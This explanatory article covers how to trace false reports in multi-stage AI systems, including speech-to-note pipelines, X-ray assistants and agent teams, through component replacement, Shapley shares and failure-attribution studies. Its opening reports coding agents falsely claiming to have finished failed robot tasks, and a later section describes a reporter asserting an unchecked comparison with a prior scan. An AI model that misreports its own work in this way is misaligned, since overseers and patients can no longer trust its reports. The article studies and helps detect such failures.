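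*RUIBench* (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on controlling robots. In episodes where they had failed, Claude Code claimed to have finished 82.1% of the time and Codex 70.9%. In a later analysis, a fresh AI judge looked only at the last camera frames the agents had already received, and recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The analysis covered only false claims, so it doesn't measure how often the judge would reject a real success. But it suggests that the agents had often already received images showing that they had failed.

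Better messages about individual actions helped only a little. Reporting failed actions to the agents reduced the share of failed episodes in which they claimed completion from 87.5% to 81.2%. Retrying automatically reduced it to 75.0% without making the robots more successful. A gripper can close as instructed and still miss the cup, so the agent has to look at the shelf before claiming that the cup is there.

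The same applies to the booking. The reporter can honestly describe the message as "The booking system accepted the request." "Your scan is booked" is a stronger claim, and the reporter is at fault if it could have looked up the appointment but made that claim without checking. If it did look, and the calendar wrongly listed the appointment, it made an honest mistake. Caveats should depend on how reliable the tool is and how much harm an error could do, because adding one to every routine result would train users to ignore them.

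Testers can make the same mistake as the reporter. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents' rates of false success ranged from 13% to 89% depending on the model, and that AI judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the task was complete. A tester should therefore check whether the appointment exists rather than rely on how convincingly the agent says it does.

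### From an invented sentence to a line in a medical note

In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used Whisper large-v3 to transcribe simulated consultations and a large Qwen3 model to turn the transcripts into structured notes. They added background noise to the recordings and kept everything else fixed, so they could attribute any change in the notes to the noise.

In a clean recording, a patient describes a dull ache in the right ankle. The transcript of a noisy version adds two sentences the patient never said: "Have you noticed blood in your stool at all? I take Metformin." Jiang and colleagues report that such additions put unsupported symptoms and medications into the clinical note. If the note then lists metformin, a diabetes drug, as a current medication, a later doctor could conclude that the patient has diabetes.

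| Stage | What happens | Warning that someone could have built in |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Noise follows the patient's remark about the ankle | The recorder marks the stretch as noisy or without clear speech |
| Speech recogniser | Whisper adds the two sentences | A probe on the encoder detects likely invention, or a second recogniser produces different words |
| Handover | Software passes on the transcript as plain text | The software keeps any warning attached to the sentence |
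| Reporter | The language model lists metformin as a medication | The model points out that the sentences don't fit the conversation |
| Evidence check | A program finds the quotation in the transcript and keeps the entry | The program sends the matching audio for a second transcription |
| Sign-off | The clinician reads the note | The note marks metformin as unconfirmed and links to the recording |

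The evidence check is the easiest stage to overestimate, because it compares the note only with the transcript, which may itself be wrong. Jiang and colleagues built one that deletes any quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the transcript, then empties important fields that have no quotation left. Combined with a second language-model pass to remove unsupported content, it reduced unsafe notes from 40.44% to 33.46% under the loudest ambient noise. The check can catch a medication that the reporter invented, but a mistranscribed "I take Metformin" passes because those words are in the transcript. The quotation then makes the error look well supported.

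The share of wrong words, the usual measure of transcript quality, might not reveal the problem either, because two invented sentences hardly change it over a long consultation. With mild ambient noise, that share rose only from 16.54% to 17.25%, while the share of unsafe notes doubled from 13.60% to 27.21%.

If the reporter concluded from the transcript that the patient takes metformin, it didn't lie. But it had some reason for doubt, because a question about blood in the stool interrupts an account of ankle pain, and the reply doesn't answer it. A careful reporter would write something like "Metformin mentioned once, out of context; confirm with patient." Listing the drug without a caveat is therefore partly the reporter's fault, although the error began in the recogniser. In another of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the noise changed two hours of intense pain to two days. The reporter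 would have no reason to doubt "two days", so the warning would have to come from the recording or the recogniser.

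## Assigning a false report to a part

Jiang and colleagues knew what had caused the invented metformin because they had added the noise themselves. Someone who finds a false report in ordinary use has to work backwards from it, and several parts may have contributed. Xiao and colleagues point out that the false report alone doesn't identify the part responsible. The most direct way to find out is component replacement, in which a tester swaps one part for something that does its job perfectly, runs the system again and checks whether the report is now true. Unlike probing and patching, this doesn't require access to a model's activations, because the tester only has to change what one part passes to the next.

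### The procedure

Suppose the hospital's assistant wrote "no fracture" about an intact scan, and two radiologists agree that there is a fracture.

1. Log what crossed each boundary. Save the original scan, the resized copy that the encoder received, the search queries, the passages that came back, each tool request with its raw result, and the full prompt.
2. Reproduce the failure. Run the same inputs several times, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the false report appears in 60% of runs, a change that does nothing will seem to fix it in 40% of single reruns. Five true reports in a row would happen by luck only about 1% of the time.
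3. Replace one part at a time with a perfect substitute. A radiologist's description can stand in for the encoder and connector, the right passage for the retriever, and a correct result for a tool. Rerun everything downstream, then restore the original part before replacing another.
4. Restore all the original inputs and replace the reporter with a careful reader, such as a doctor or a stronger model, who gets exactly what the reporter got.
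5. Replace parts in combination, and repeat the whole procedure on questions that the assistant answered correctly, since a substitute can also turn true reports into false ones.

It also helps to ask each question without the image, as *Lost in Perception* (2026) does with physics and geometry diagrams. If the model does about as well without the diagram, it is effectively answering from the text.

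Step 4 is hard to apply to images because no doctor can read 729 vectors. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, avoid this problem by having the tested model describe the image before it sees the question. A stronger model then answers from that description. The four models they tested scored only 0.1 to 3.4 percentage points lower on average when they answered from their own descriptions instead of the images, so the descriptions seem to keep most of what the models can use. However, if the tested model misreads the image vectors when it writes the description, the error counts against perception even when the encoder worked correctly.

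When passages are missing, the search queries also need checking, because the reporter often writes them. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) attributes the error to the retriever only if at least one query was for the right information and still returned poor evidence. If every query was faulty, the error lies with whichever part wrote them.

### Dividing 30 false reports between two parts

Suppose the tester asks the assistant 100 questions about wrist scans. A false report means a false statement without a caveat, so "I can't tell from this scan" doesn't count. The tester runs all four combinations of encoder and reporter, counting the connector as part of the encoder.

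| Encoder | Reporter | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| As deployed | As deployed | 30 |
| Perfect image descriptions | As deployed | 12 |
| As deployed | Ideal reporter | 10 |
| Perfect image descriptions | Ideal reporter | 0 |

If the tester repairs the encoder first, 18 of the 30 false reports disappear, and repairing the reporter removes the other 12. If the tester repairs the reporter first, 20 disappear, and repairing the encoder removes the other 10. The number of errors assigned to the encoder therefore depends on the order of repair.

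A common way to settle this is to average over the possible orders. The result is the Shapley value, which, according to *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), dates from 1953 and began as the unique fair division rule for cooperative games. For n parts, the share of part i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the number of errors that disappear when the tester replaces every part in the set S, and the sum runs over all sets that leave out part i. With two parts, the encoder gets (18 + 10)/2 = 14 and the reporter gets (20 + 12)/2 = 16.

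The number of combinations doubles with each extra part. *Who's the MVP?* (2025) applies the method to agents with modules such as planning, reasoning, action and reflection, and runs every combination of default and replacement modules. Four modules require 16 combinations, and the six parts in the hospital assistant's training map would require 64.

The Shapley shares are a reasonable summary, but they can make the division look more definite than it is. Assume that neither repair causes new errors, and sort the 30 false reports by which repair would remove them. The encoder repair alone removes 18 and the reporter repair alone removes 20, which adds up to 38. Errors that either repair would remove appear twice in that total, and errors that need both repairs don't appear at all. Since there are only 30 errors, the ones that either repair would remove must outnumber the ones that need both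 by 8. Beyond that, the totals leave a wide range open:

| What removes the error | If no error needs both repairs | If ten errors need both |
|---|---|---|
| Only the encoder repair | 10 | 0 |
| Only the reporter repair | 12 | 2 |
| Either repair alone | 8 | 18 |
| Both repairs together, but neither alone | 0 | 10 |

The Shapley shares are 14 and 16 in both columns because the method splits every error in the last two rows equally. But 22 of the 30 errors in the left column have one clear source, compared with only 2 in the right column.

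Repairing either the encoder or the reporter would remove some errors. For example, the encoder might render a scan poorly. A good description would settle the question, and a careful reporter would have expressed uncertainty given the poor encoding. There is no fact about which part "really" caused that error, because fixing either would have been enough. Other errors need both repairs. For example, the encoder might lose a fracture and the reporter might confuse the two bones of the forearm. Even with a perfect description, the reporter would put the fracture in the wrong bone.

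A tester who keeps the result for each question can fill in the table exactly and see whether the repairs caused new errors. For example, the encoder repair might have removed 21 false reports and created 3. The total would still fall by 18, but the calculation above would be wrong.

### An early test on an image captioner

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) used people as the perfect substitutes for the parts of a three-stage system that captioned photographs. A visual detector listed words for what was in the picture, a language model turned the words into 500 possible captions without seeing the picture, and a reranker chose the best one. For 1,000 photographs, paid online workers corrected the detector's list, struck out captions that were absurd or badly written, or picked the best of the reranker's top ten. The researchers fed each correction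 back into the system, ran the remaining stages and asked workers to rate the new caption.

| Part that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Caption reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker, but the experiment showed they were wrong. The complete set of corrections cost $1,850.

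The three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, slightly less than the 29.1 points from correcting everything. In the X-ray example, by contrast, the separate gains added up to more than the total. The shortfall here suggests that some captions needed more than one correction. These results cover only five of the eight possible combinations of corrections, too few to calculate Shapley shares.

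Nushi and colleagues also found that a correct repair can make the output worse. In one case, the detector wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When workers removed the word, the language model, which assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses, produced a caption about a person instead. Correcting the detector's list of activities lowered the overall share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. A tester who saw only that figure might conclude that the detector's activity words were fine, when in fact the next stage couldn't use better ones.

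The large gain from replacing the reranker also needs careful interpretation, because the workers who replaced it could see the photograph and avoid captions that named the wrong object. Some of the errors they corrected had therefore started in the detector. The result is good evidence that better reranking would have helped, but weaker evidence that the reranker had caused those errors.

### How the choice of substitute changes the shares

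The same problem affects the X-ray example. The radiologist's description might read "hairline fracture near the end of the radius", which leaves the reporter little to do but copy it. A more cautious description might read "a thin dark line crosses the edge of the bone", so the reporter has to work out what the line means. Suppose the deployed reporter makes 20 false reports with the cautious descriptions instead of 12, while the ideal reporter still makes none. The encoder's share is then 10 in either order, so the Shapley division changes from 14 and 16 to 10 and 20, even though the assistant is the same.

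In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B to count things in 332 altered pictures, such as the legs of a pig. The model was right 4.2% of the time. It was right every time when a written sentence replaced the picture, but the sentence stated the count. A tester who relied on this replacement alone would blame perception for every error.

Ding and colleagues also asked the model to draw a box around each leg or other item. It drew the right number of boxes in 95 of the 332 cases, but still gave the wrong count in 88 of those. So in over a quarter of the wrong answers, the model could apparently find all the items when told to look for them, but didn't use this ability when it answered. Some of the box counts may have been right by luck. But the model can't work out where to put a box from a remembered count, so the boxes are better evidence of perception than a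 number alone.

They measure this failure with pairs of pictures, such as the edited pig and the original. If C is the model's answer, A is its set of boxes, and v and v′ are the two pictures, then for a question q:

USE = Pr[ C(v, q) ≠ C(v′, q), given that A(v, q) and A(v′, q) differ ]

A low score means the answer stays the same even when the model's own boxes change. Testers can calculate the score for a closed model, without knowing the right answers.

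A substitute may also be a kind of input that the reporter handles badly. On 436 geometry problems, Qwen3-VL-8B got 54.1% right with the figures and 49.5% with a human-written text version. A tester who treated the text as a perfect substitute for the encoder's output would have to assign the encoder a negative share of the errors. When Ding and colleagues let the model reason step by step, it did better with the text than with the figures (75.9% against 72.5%). These differences are small, and chance may explain part of them, but they fit a finding by Jing and colleagues that LLaVA's accuracy fell when it was given correct written facts about the relations between objects.

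For this reason, *Lost in Perception* goes too far when it treats human captions as "eliminating perception errors entirely". A good caption removes the need to read the diagram, but it also changes the length and wording of the prompt, and the caption's writer has already decided what is relevant. A useful check is to give the reporter both the original image and the description. If the false report disappears with both but not with the description alone, the reporter probably has trouble with the format.

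Yang and colleagues run both versions and count an error as recovered if either works. They also use two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and accept a recovery from either. This reduces the risk of blaming the format, but gives every error several chances to be corrected by luck. They test only questions that the model originally got wrong, so their measure can't count right answers that the substitute would turn wrong. Better descriptions and stronger reasoning recover some of the same errors, and Yang and colleagues say that their index isn't a decomposition of the errors.

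The comparison of models is still useful because it shows that each part's share of the errors can change with the model. On the general benchmark MME, better reasoning recovered more errors than better descriptions did for two Qwen models, but better descriptions recovered far more for Gemma-3-27B. On MathVista, which is supposed to test mathematical reasoning, better descriptions recovered more errors than better reasoning did for all four models. A developer who replaces the language model therefore needs to repeat the attribution.

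The share of errors due to each part also depends on the questions. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) sampled 200 errors from a retrieval system and attributed 32.5% to failure to retrieve the evidence and 31.0% to the language model, which received the evidence but still gave a flawed answer. On TriviaQA, which has many questions about obscure facts, retrieval accounted for 47% of errors. The other 36.5% of the full sample came from the system's own decision steps, such as splitting up questions and filtering passages, and a tester who replaced only the retriever and the reporter might miss these errors.

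### Separating perception, recognition and knowledge

A model can also give a false answer about a picture because it is wrong about a fact the picture doesn't show. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that recognised a Pale Tussock Moth but wrongly said it was native to the east coast of North America. In another picture, the model mistook Mukden Palace in Shenyang for the Forbidden City in Beijing. A better description of the palace's roofs might not have helped, since the model had to know which palace has such roofs.

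Vo and colleagues sort errors with a series of checks:

- Recognition. They ask whether the picture shows the right thing, by name, and then ask the same about three wrong names. The model passes only with one "yes" and three "no" answers.
- Visual evidence. They damage pictures that the model can recognise, step by step, until it fails. These are failures of perception by construction.
- Access to the fact. If the model recognises the subject but answers wrongly, they repeat the question with the name included. A right answer now means that the model had the fact but didn't retrieve it from the picture. A wrong answer counts as an unknown fact.

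Four open models answered questions about plants and animals and about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. Missing knowledge was usually the largest category, accounting for 51–64% of the plant and animal questions and about 37% of the others. Recognition failures accounted for 6–26%, depending on the model and the questions. In another 13–21% of cases, the model succeeded only when the question named the subject.

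These shares come from an unusually hard set of questions, because Vo and colleagues removed every question that any of the models could answer when shown a blank white picture. They also created the damaged pictures themselves, so the study doesn't show how often poor images cause errors in practice.

They then trained simple probes to predict the type of failure before the model answered, and used GPT-5 to carry out the matching repair. Depending on the prediction, it restored the picture, identified the subject, rewrote the question or supplied relevant facts. Accuracy was 31 to 39 percentage points higher than with no repair. This shows that the labels can be useful, but not that they are correct, because facts from GPT-5 could help with many questions whatever had gone wrong. A stronger test would give some questions the wrong repair on purpose and check whether it helps less.

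Vo and colleagues warn that their labels aren't causal ground truth. *VRIQ* (2026), which sorts errors on visual puzzles by whether the model can describe the puzzle correctly, includes a similar warning. One reason is that a reasoning model may start solving the puzzle before it writes the description.

For the hospital's assistant, the distinction matters most among the 16 errors assigned to the reporter, which could be a mixture of missing medical knowledge, poor reasoning and evidence that it received but didn't use. If the assistant correctly reports a fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, but gives the wrong healing time, an ideal reporter would remove the error but a perfect description of the scan would not.

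### Finding the faulty step in a team of agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents, each a language model with its own role and tools. A single run can have more than a hundred steps, so replacing them one by one takes a lot of computation. Researchers have therefore tried giving the log to a language model and asking it where the run went wrong.

The best-known test is the Who&When dataset. Zhang, Yin and colleagues built it from 184 failures of 127 systems for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). They call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and letting the run continue properly from there, would turn failure into success. If several mistakes are decisive, the earliest one counts. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs. They judged what a correction would have done by reading the logs, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels before discussing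 them.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the best result for naming the responsible agent was 53.5%, when the model read the whole log at once. It then found the exact step only about 9% of the time. The best result for finding the step was 14.2%, when the model read the log one step at a time. Choosing a step at random would have scored about 12%, averaged the same way.

Later methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then follows suspicious steps forwards and backwards through the map. In one failed run, one agent retrieved a table of film rankings, a second left out the film *Demon Slayer* when comparing two rankings, and the final answer was five films instead of six. The map connects these steps, so the judge can check the comparison against the table and find that the table was right.

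With GLM-5.2, this method named the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When failures and the right step in 52.7%. When the same model read the whole log without the method, it scored 62.5% for the agent and 17.9% for the step. So newer models have improved at naming the agent, but most of the progress on finding the step has come from the method.

On part of a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, Deng and colleagues' method found the step with the error 80.3% of the time, compared with 69.7% for reading the whole log. The errors in that dataset were planted deliberately. Planted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones, so a high score may not carry over to ordinary failures.

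Planted errors have the advantage that their location is certain. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted faults at known stages of a three-stage search and let the system continue from there. One automatic method found 91% of the faults at the first stage and none at the second or third, because it attributed 96% of all failures to the first stage. Tests of such tools should therefore include faults at several stages. At the later stages, a language-model judge and a method that repairs one stage at a time found only 25–48% of the faults. One difficulty is that later steps adapt to the fault, so the finished log may no longer show where it began.

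Human experts also disagree about where a run went wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 logs and differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert thought an agent should have searched the web first, while another thought it could start by writing code. The paper suggests ranking steps by how many experts marked them, which seems more useful to a developer than one label. Because experts disagree this often, a low score on Who&When may partly reflect reasonable disagreement with the label.

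Which part is held responsible also depends on the rule for assigning blame. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) assign the failure to a later agent, rather than the one that made the earliest mistake, if the later agent was supposed to catch that mistake and didn't. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the speech recogniser is responsible for the metformin entry, because correcting the transcript would have corrected the note. Chen and colleagues' rule makes the reporter responsible if it was told to flag doubtful medications. A report of such a test should state which rule it used.

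### Missing logs and parts that belong to other companies

Chen and colleagues also tested how much their judge's accuracy depends on the logs. They collected 220 failures with complete records, including what each agent received, and then hid everything except the agents' outputs. The judge found the right step in 30% of cases with the complete records and 17% with outputs alone. For the right agent, the figures were 66% and 54%. They estimate that a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, which records only outputs.

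A tester often needs the missing inputs to judge the reporter. If the log contains only "All tests passed", the reporter may have ignored a failure or received a faulty summary. Complete records helped much more than letting the judge rerun parts of the system, which raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. However, the reruns in that study tested candidates the judge had already picked from the log, and systematic replacement might do better.

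The hospital may be unable to get complete logs because it doesn't own all the parts. One company might supply the language model and its encoder, another might host them, and a third might sell the document search. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call this arrangement an AI supply chain and note that each party can usually see and control only what it manages. Open weights don't solve the problem, since the software around an open model can still be hidden.

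They argue that most audits test either the model alone or the finished application as a black box, and so miss the steps in between. In their invented example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a classifier from an outside supplier labels the case a crisis, and the system files a formal report, although the employee was only briefly stressed. Each part may have worked as its supplier intended and could pass a separate test, yet replacing any one of them might prevent the report.

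What counts as a part also depends on who is testing. The hospital sees the supplier's model as one part that takes a scan and returns text, while the supplier sees resizing software, an encoder, a connector, a language model and perhaps a filter. If the hospital replaces the scan with a written description and the false report disappears, it still can't tell whether the resizing or the encoder lost the fracture. To narrow it down, the hospital would have to send a scan it has already shrunk to the encoder's input size, if it knows that size, or get the supplier to run the test.

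### Cause, dishonesty and responsibility

Component replacement shows what would have prevented a false report, but not whether any part was dishonest. For example, a reporter that misreads a correct description causes the error but may still be honest.

A clean result for the reporter does not rule out dishonesty either. Suppose the encoder's output omitted the fracture, and the reporter wrote, "There is no fracture, and no change since last year's scan," after noting in its trace that it had never opened last year's scan. The encoder still caused the error about the fracture. But the claim about last year's scan goes against the reporter's judgment, even if it happens to be true. The tester has to check each claim separately, using the evidence about the reporter's judgment rather than the replacement results.

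Xiao and colleagues suggest an experiment that covers both questions. The tester keeps the language model fixed and varies the surrounding software, for example by changing how it summarises a failed tool result. If the reporter's judgment and claim change together, the summary misled it. If the judgment stays correct and only the claim is false, the claim is an honesty bug, even though the software may have pressured the reporter.

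Whether a company is legally or morally responsible is a further question, because it depends on what people knew and what they had a duty to do. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a way to connect it to the technical evidence. They begin with a list of which party developed, supplied or maintains each part. A party's causal contribution to a harm is the probability of the harm as things were, minus its probability with that party's relevant decisions removed or neutralised:

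κ = Pr[harm | what happened] − Pr[harm | the same without the party's decisions]

A party's share of responsibility is then proportional to κ, but only if that party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. If the supplier's documents say that the encoder often misses hairline fractures, and the hospital uses it without a second reader, the hospital could have foreseen the harm. Hu and colleagues judge foreseeability by what a reasonably informed party in that role should have known, so a supplier who never tested the encoder on fractures can't use its ignorance as an excuse.

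The formula sets κ to zero for both suppliers when a report would be true only if both parts were corrected. This happens when the encoder loses the fracture and the reporter would have named the wrong bone anyway. On the figures in the right-hand column of the earlier table, it would apply to 10 of the 30 false reports, even though both parts were faulty each time. Shapley averaging would attribute half of those errors to each supplier, which seems fairer.

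Hu and colleagues assign any remaining responsibility to the institutions that could have closed the gap through standards, certification, monitoring or compensation. This ensures that someone is answerable, but it could also let two careless suppliers shift responsibility for their combined faults to a regulator. The scheme is a proposal, and a contract or a court may divide responsibility differently. A hospital that wants to rely on this kind of evidence should make access to the suppliers' logs a condition of purchase, since it may be unable to reconstruct the logs after a patient is harmed.

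## Choosing a repair and counting its cost

Suppose component replacement shows that the hospital's assistant would have reported a fracture correctly given a good description of the scan. The engineers still have several repairs to choose from, and most fix only one kind of fault. Adjusting the language model helps only if the detail reaches it, and a sharper image does little if the model already receives the detail but doesn't use it.

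### Recovering lost detail

A closer look at the image is usually worth trying first, because it needs no training. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 567 cases in which zooming in corrected an error by one of three vision-language models. The researchers tried several versions of the second look, such as encoding the same shrunken pixels again, enlarging them, or returning to the full-resolution original. They counted a version as the fix only if the same operation on a random region didn't also work. In one example, purple was visible in the shrunken picture, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B read it correctly only after the researchers enlarged those pixels eight times in each direction. Enlarging spreads the region over more of the encoder's patches, though it adds no information. Cropping and enlarging the wrist may therefore help even when an engineer has only a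 small copy of an X-ray.

More pixels take longer to process. According to *Not All Visual Tokens Are Equally Safe to Remove* (2026), cutting the number of image vectors from the full-resolution level to 304 reduced the average delay from 482 to 356 milliseconds. The extra detail may also be useless. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a 4.8-fold increase in prompt length brought no gain on pictures of large digits and shapes, because accuracy was already perfect. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) cites evidence that enlarging or padding an image can even lower the accuracy of open models. A reasonable compromise is to zoom only when the question requires it. *Q-Zoom* (2026) does this and reports accuracy gains of 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points on Qwen models.

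If zooming doesn't help, the encoder may need replacing. Song and colleagues, whose study of joint training appears above, compared encoders of 86 million and 1 billion parameters, each paired with a 3-billion-parameter language model. The larger encoder raised scores by 10.6 percentage points on questions about text and charts, but by only 1.9 points on questions that depend mostly on knowledge. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found that a stronger encoder helped with fine distinctions but had little effect on general benchmarks. A hospital that compares encoders on a general benchmark could easily miss a difference in how well they detect hairline fractures.

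*LeVLJEPA* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison of encoders, which freezes the encoder and the language model, trains only the connector, and repeats the test with a second language model. If one encoder does better on fracture questions with both language models, the advantage probably comes from the encoder.

Adding a second encoder doesn't always help. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders*, replaced one encoder's output with zeros and measured the share of accuracy lost. In one model, zeroing a single encoder removed 93% of the accuracy on text and charts. In Cambrian-1 8B, however, removing one of the four encoders raised accuracy on vision-centred questions by 16%. Zeros are an unfamiliar input for a model trained with all its encoders, so the large drops may overstate an encoder's contribution,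 but that doesn't explain why removing one would help. Extra encoders also slow the model down. Switching off three of the five in Eagle-X5 7B cut the delay by 19.5% and kept over 96% of its performance.

Engineers can also train the encoder together with the reporter. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes the evidence for this as mixed, and *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) found only small differences between frozen and trainable encoders. But *FineViT* (2026) found that unfreezing the encoder helped most with tasks such as reading charts and locating objects, and that a frozen one was good enough for general tasks. The studies may therefore disagree mostly because they averaged over different tasks. In *Hallucination at a Glance* (2025), training only the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised the model's average score by 1.31 points, and training the language model as well added another 1.34.

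Improving an encoder can take relatively little computation. Song and colleagues did it in 18 hours on eight H100 processors, less than 1% of the computation that standard encoder pretraining takes. But training can't recover a detail that the software discarded before the encoder received its input.

### Contrastive decoding

When the detail reaches the language model but the prior overrides it, the repair has to give the image more influence over the answer. Contrastive decoding tries to do this by running the model twice for each token, once with the clear image and once with a degraded copy. The run with the degraded copy should rely more on the prior, so subtracting its scores should leave more of what came from the image:

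combined score = (1 + α) × score with clear image − α × score with degraded image

Here α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 1, a missed fracture might come out like this:

| Answer | Clear scan | Degraded scan | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fracture" | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| "No fracture" | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

The model would normally answer "no fracture", but the combined scores favour "fracture" because degrading the scan lowered the score for "fracture" by 1.5 and the score for "no fracture" by only 0.2. If the encoder had not captured the fracture, the original and degraded scans would give much the same scores, and the subtraction would change almost nothing.

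In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether the correction depends on the image in this way. They compared three versions: VCD adds noise to the image, ICD adds a misleading instruction, and SID keeps only the least informative image vectors. They took the POPE questions to which LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" and checked whether the correction lowered the score for "yes" more when the object was absent. For VCD it hardly did (AUC 0.523), and VCD pushed 96.5% of the wrong "yes" answers further towards "yes". One reason is that the noisy run still contained much of the information about whether the object was there, so subtracting that run removed the information.

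They also added one fixed number to the yes/no score of every question, regardless of the picture. The best number gave 86.86% accuracy, more than any of the three contrastive methods and more than the 85.49% the model got by choosing its most likely answer. This shows that a POPE score can rise without any better use of the image, but it isn't a repair, because they needed the correct answers to find the number.

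In captions, most of the apparent gain came from choosing words less randomly. Contrastive methods usually also discard unlikely tokens before picking one. When LLaVA chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, 57.4% of its captions mentioned an object that wasn't there. The figure was 57.2% with VCD, 51.8% with SID and 53.4% with the discarding step alone. It was 50.0% with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token and needs only one run.

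Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, found a more favourable result for some versions. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,000 photographs, each with five possible objects to choose from, and turned off the discarding step. They also included AvisC, which builds its degraded run by manipulating the image vectors.

| Method | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
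|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

SID fixed the most errors, but it also introduced 81 new ones, and it did worse when its correction was made stronger. ICD and AvisC did better with stronger corrections because their corrections were nearly always in the right direction.

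VCD didn't help in either study. Their results for ICD and SID are harder to reconcile, partly because the 71.1% baseline came from random sampling. A correction that only made the model's top answer more likely would also raise that figure, and greedy decoding might do the same without extra computation. The gains also depend on the model; ICD lowered InstructBLIP-7B's accuracy from 47.2% to 41.7%. Engineers should therefore switch to greedy decoding first, and adopt a contrastive method only if it beats greedy decoding on their own model and introduces few new errors.

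### Adjusting attention heads

Intervening on attention heads is more precise. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) split each head's output into one part from the image and one from the text. For each token, they estimate whether each part raises or lowers the score of the model's current choice. Where the two conflict, they reduce the text part in the heads that rely on it most and leave the image part unchanged.

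This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average POPE accuracy from 81.4% to 87.7%. The gain may be smaller than it looks, since Bendre and colleagues measured 85.5% for the same model with greedy decoding, although their questions may have differed. The caption results are more convincing. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 52.8% to 34.2%, while the captions became slightly longer and mentioned about the same share of the real objects.

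The method more than doubled the time per token, from 61 to 139 milliseconds. It also needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with most commercial services. Cheng and colleagues don't expect it to correct errors of perception, or errors where the image and text parts share a bias.

Permanent changes to the heads avoid most of that delay. Yang and colleagues traced LLaVA's invented objects to heads that favour text, and cut the rate of invention by a factor of up to 1.7. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) looks for heads that make a model repeat a false count from the prompt, and selects three to ten per model to switch off.

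Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) show the side effects most clearly in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*. They retrained only 32 of LLaVA's 1,024 attention heads and added a penalty on object words whenever those heads paid little attention to the image. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 37% to 23%, but the captions also shrank from 61 words to 30, and the share of real objects they mentioned fell from 78% to 70%.

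A shorter caption has fewer chances to be wrong, so some of the improvement comes from saying less. Brevity doesn't seem to explain all of it, because the share of mentioned objects that were invented also fell, from 15.6% to 9.6%. Retraining 32 random heads in the same way didn't help, so the choice of heads mattered. The captions probably got shorter because the training data used short human captions as the preferred answers. For a hospital, omitting real objects could matter more than inventing fewer, since an assistant that mentions fewer findings may leave out a fracture.

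### Passing probabilities between parts

Some errors will survive these repairs, and the reporter needs to know how likely they are. Suppose a doctor asks aloud about a patient's left wrist. A speech recogniser transcribes the question, a retriever finds the scan and a fracture detector reads it. Each module is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and all three must be right for the answer to be right. The chance of that is:

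0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

The answer is right only 51.2% of the time. But if the modules pass on bare labels, the reporter receives "left wrist", a scan and "no fracture", with no sign that any of them is doubtful. It can state the answer as certain and still be honest. The average Brier penalty is 0.488 for claiming certainty and 0.25 for saying "about 51%".

The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent. If all three modules failed on the same questions, the answer would be right 80% of the time, and if no two failed together, it would be right 40% of the time. Engineers therefore need to measure the accuracy of the whole chain as well as that of each module.

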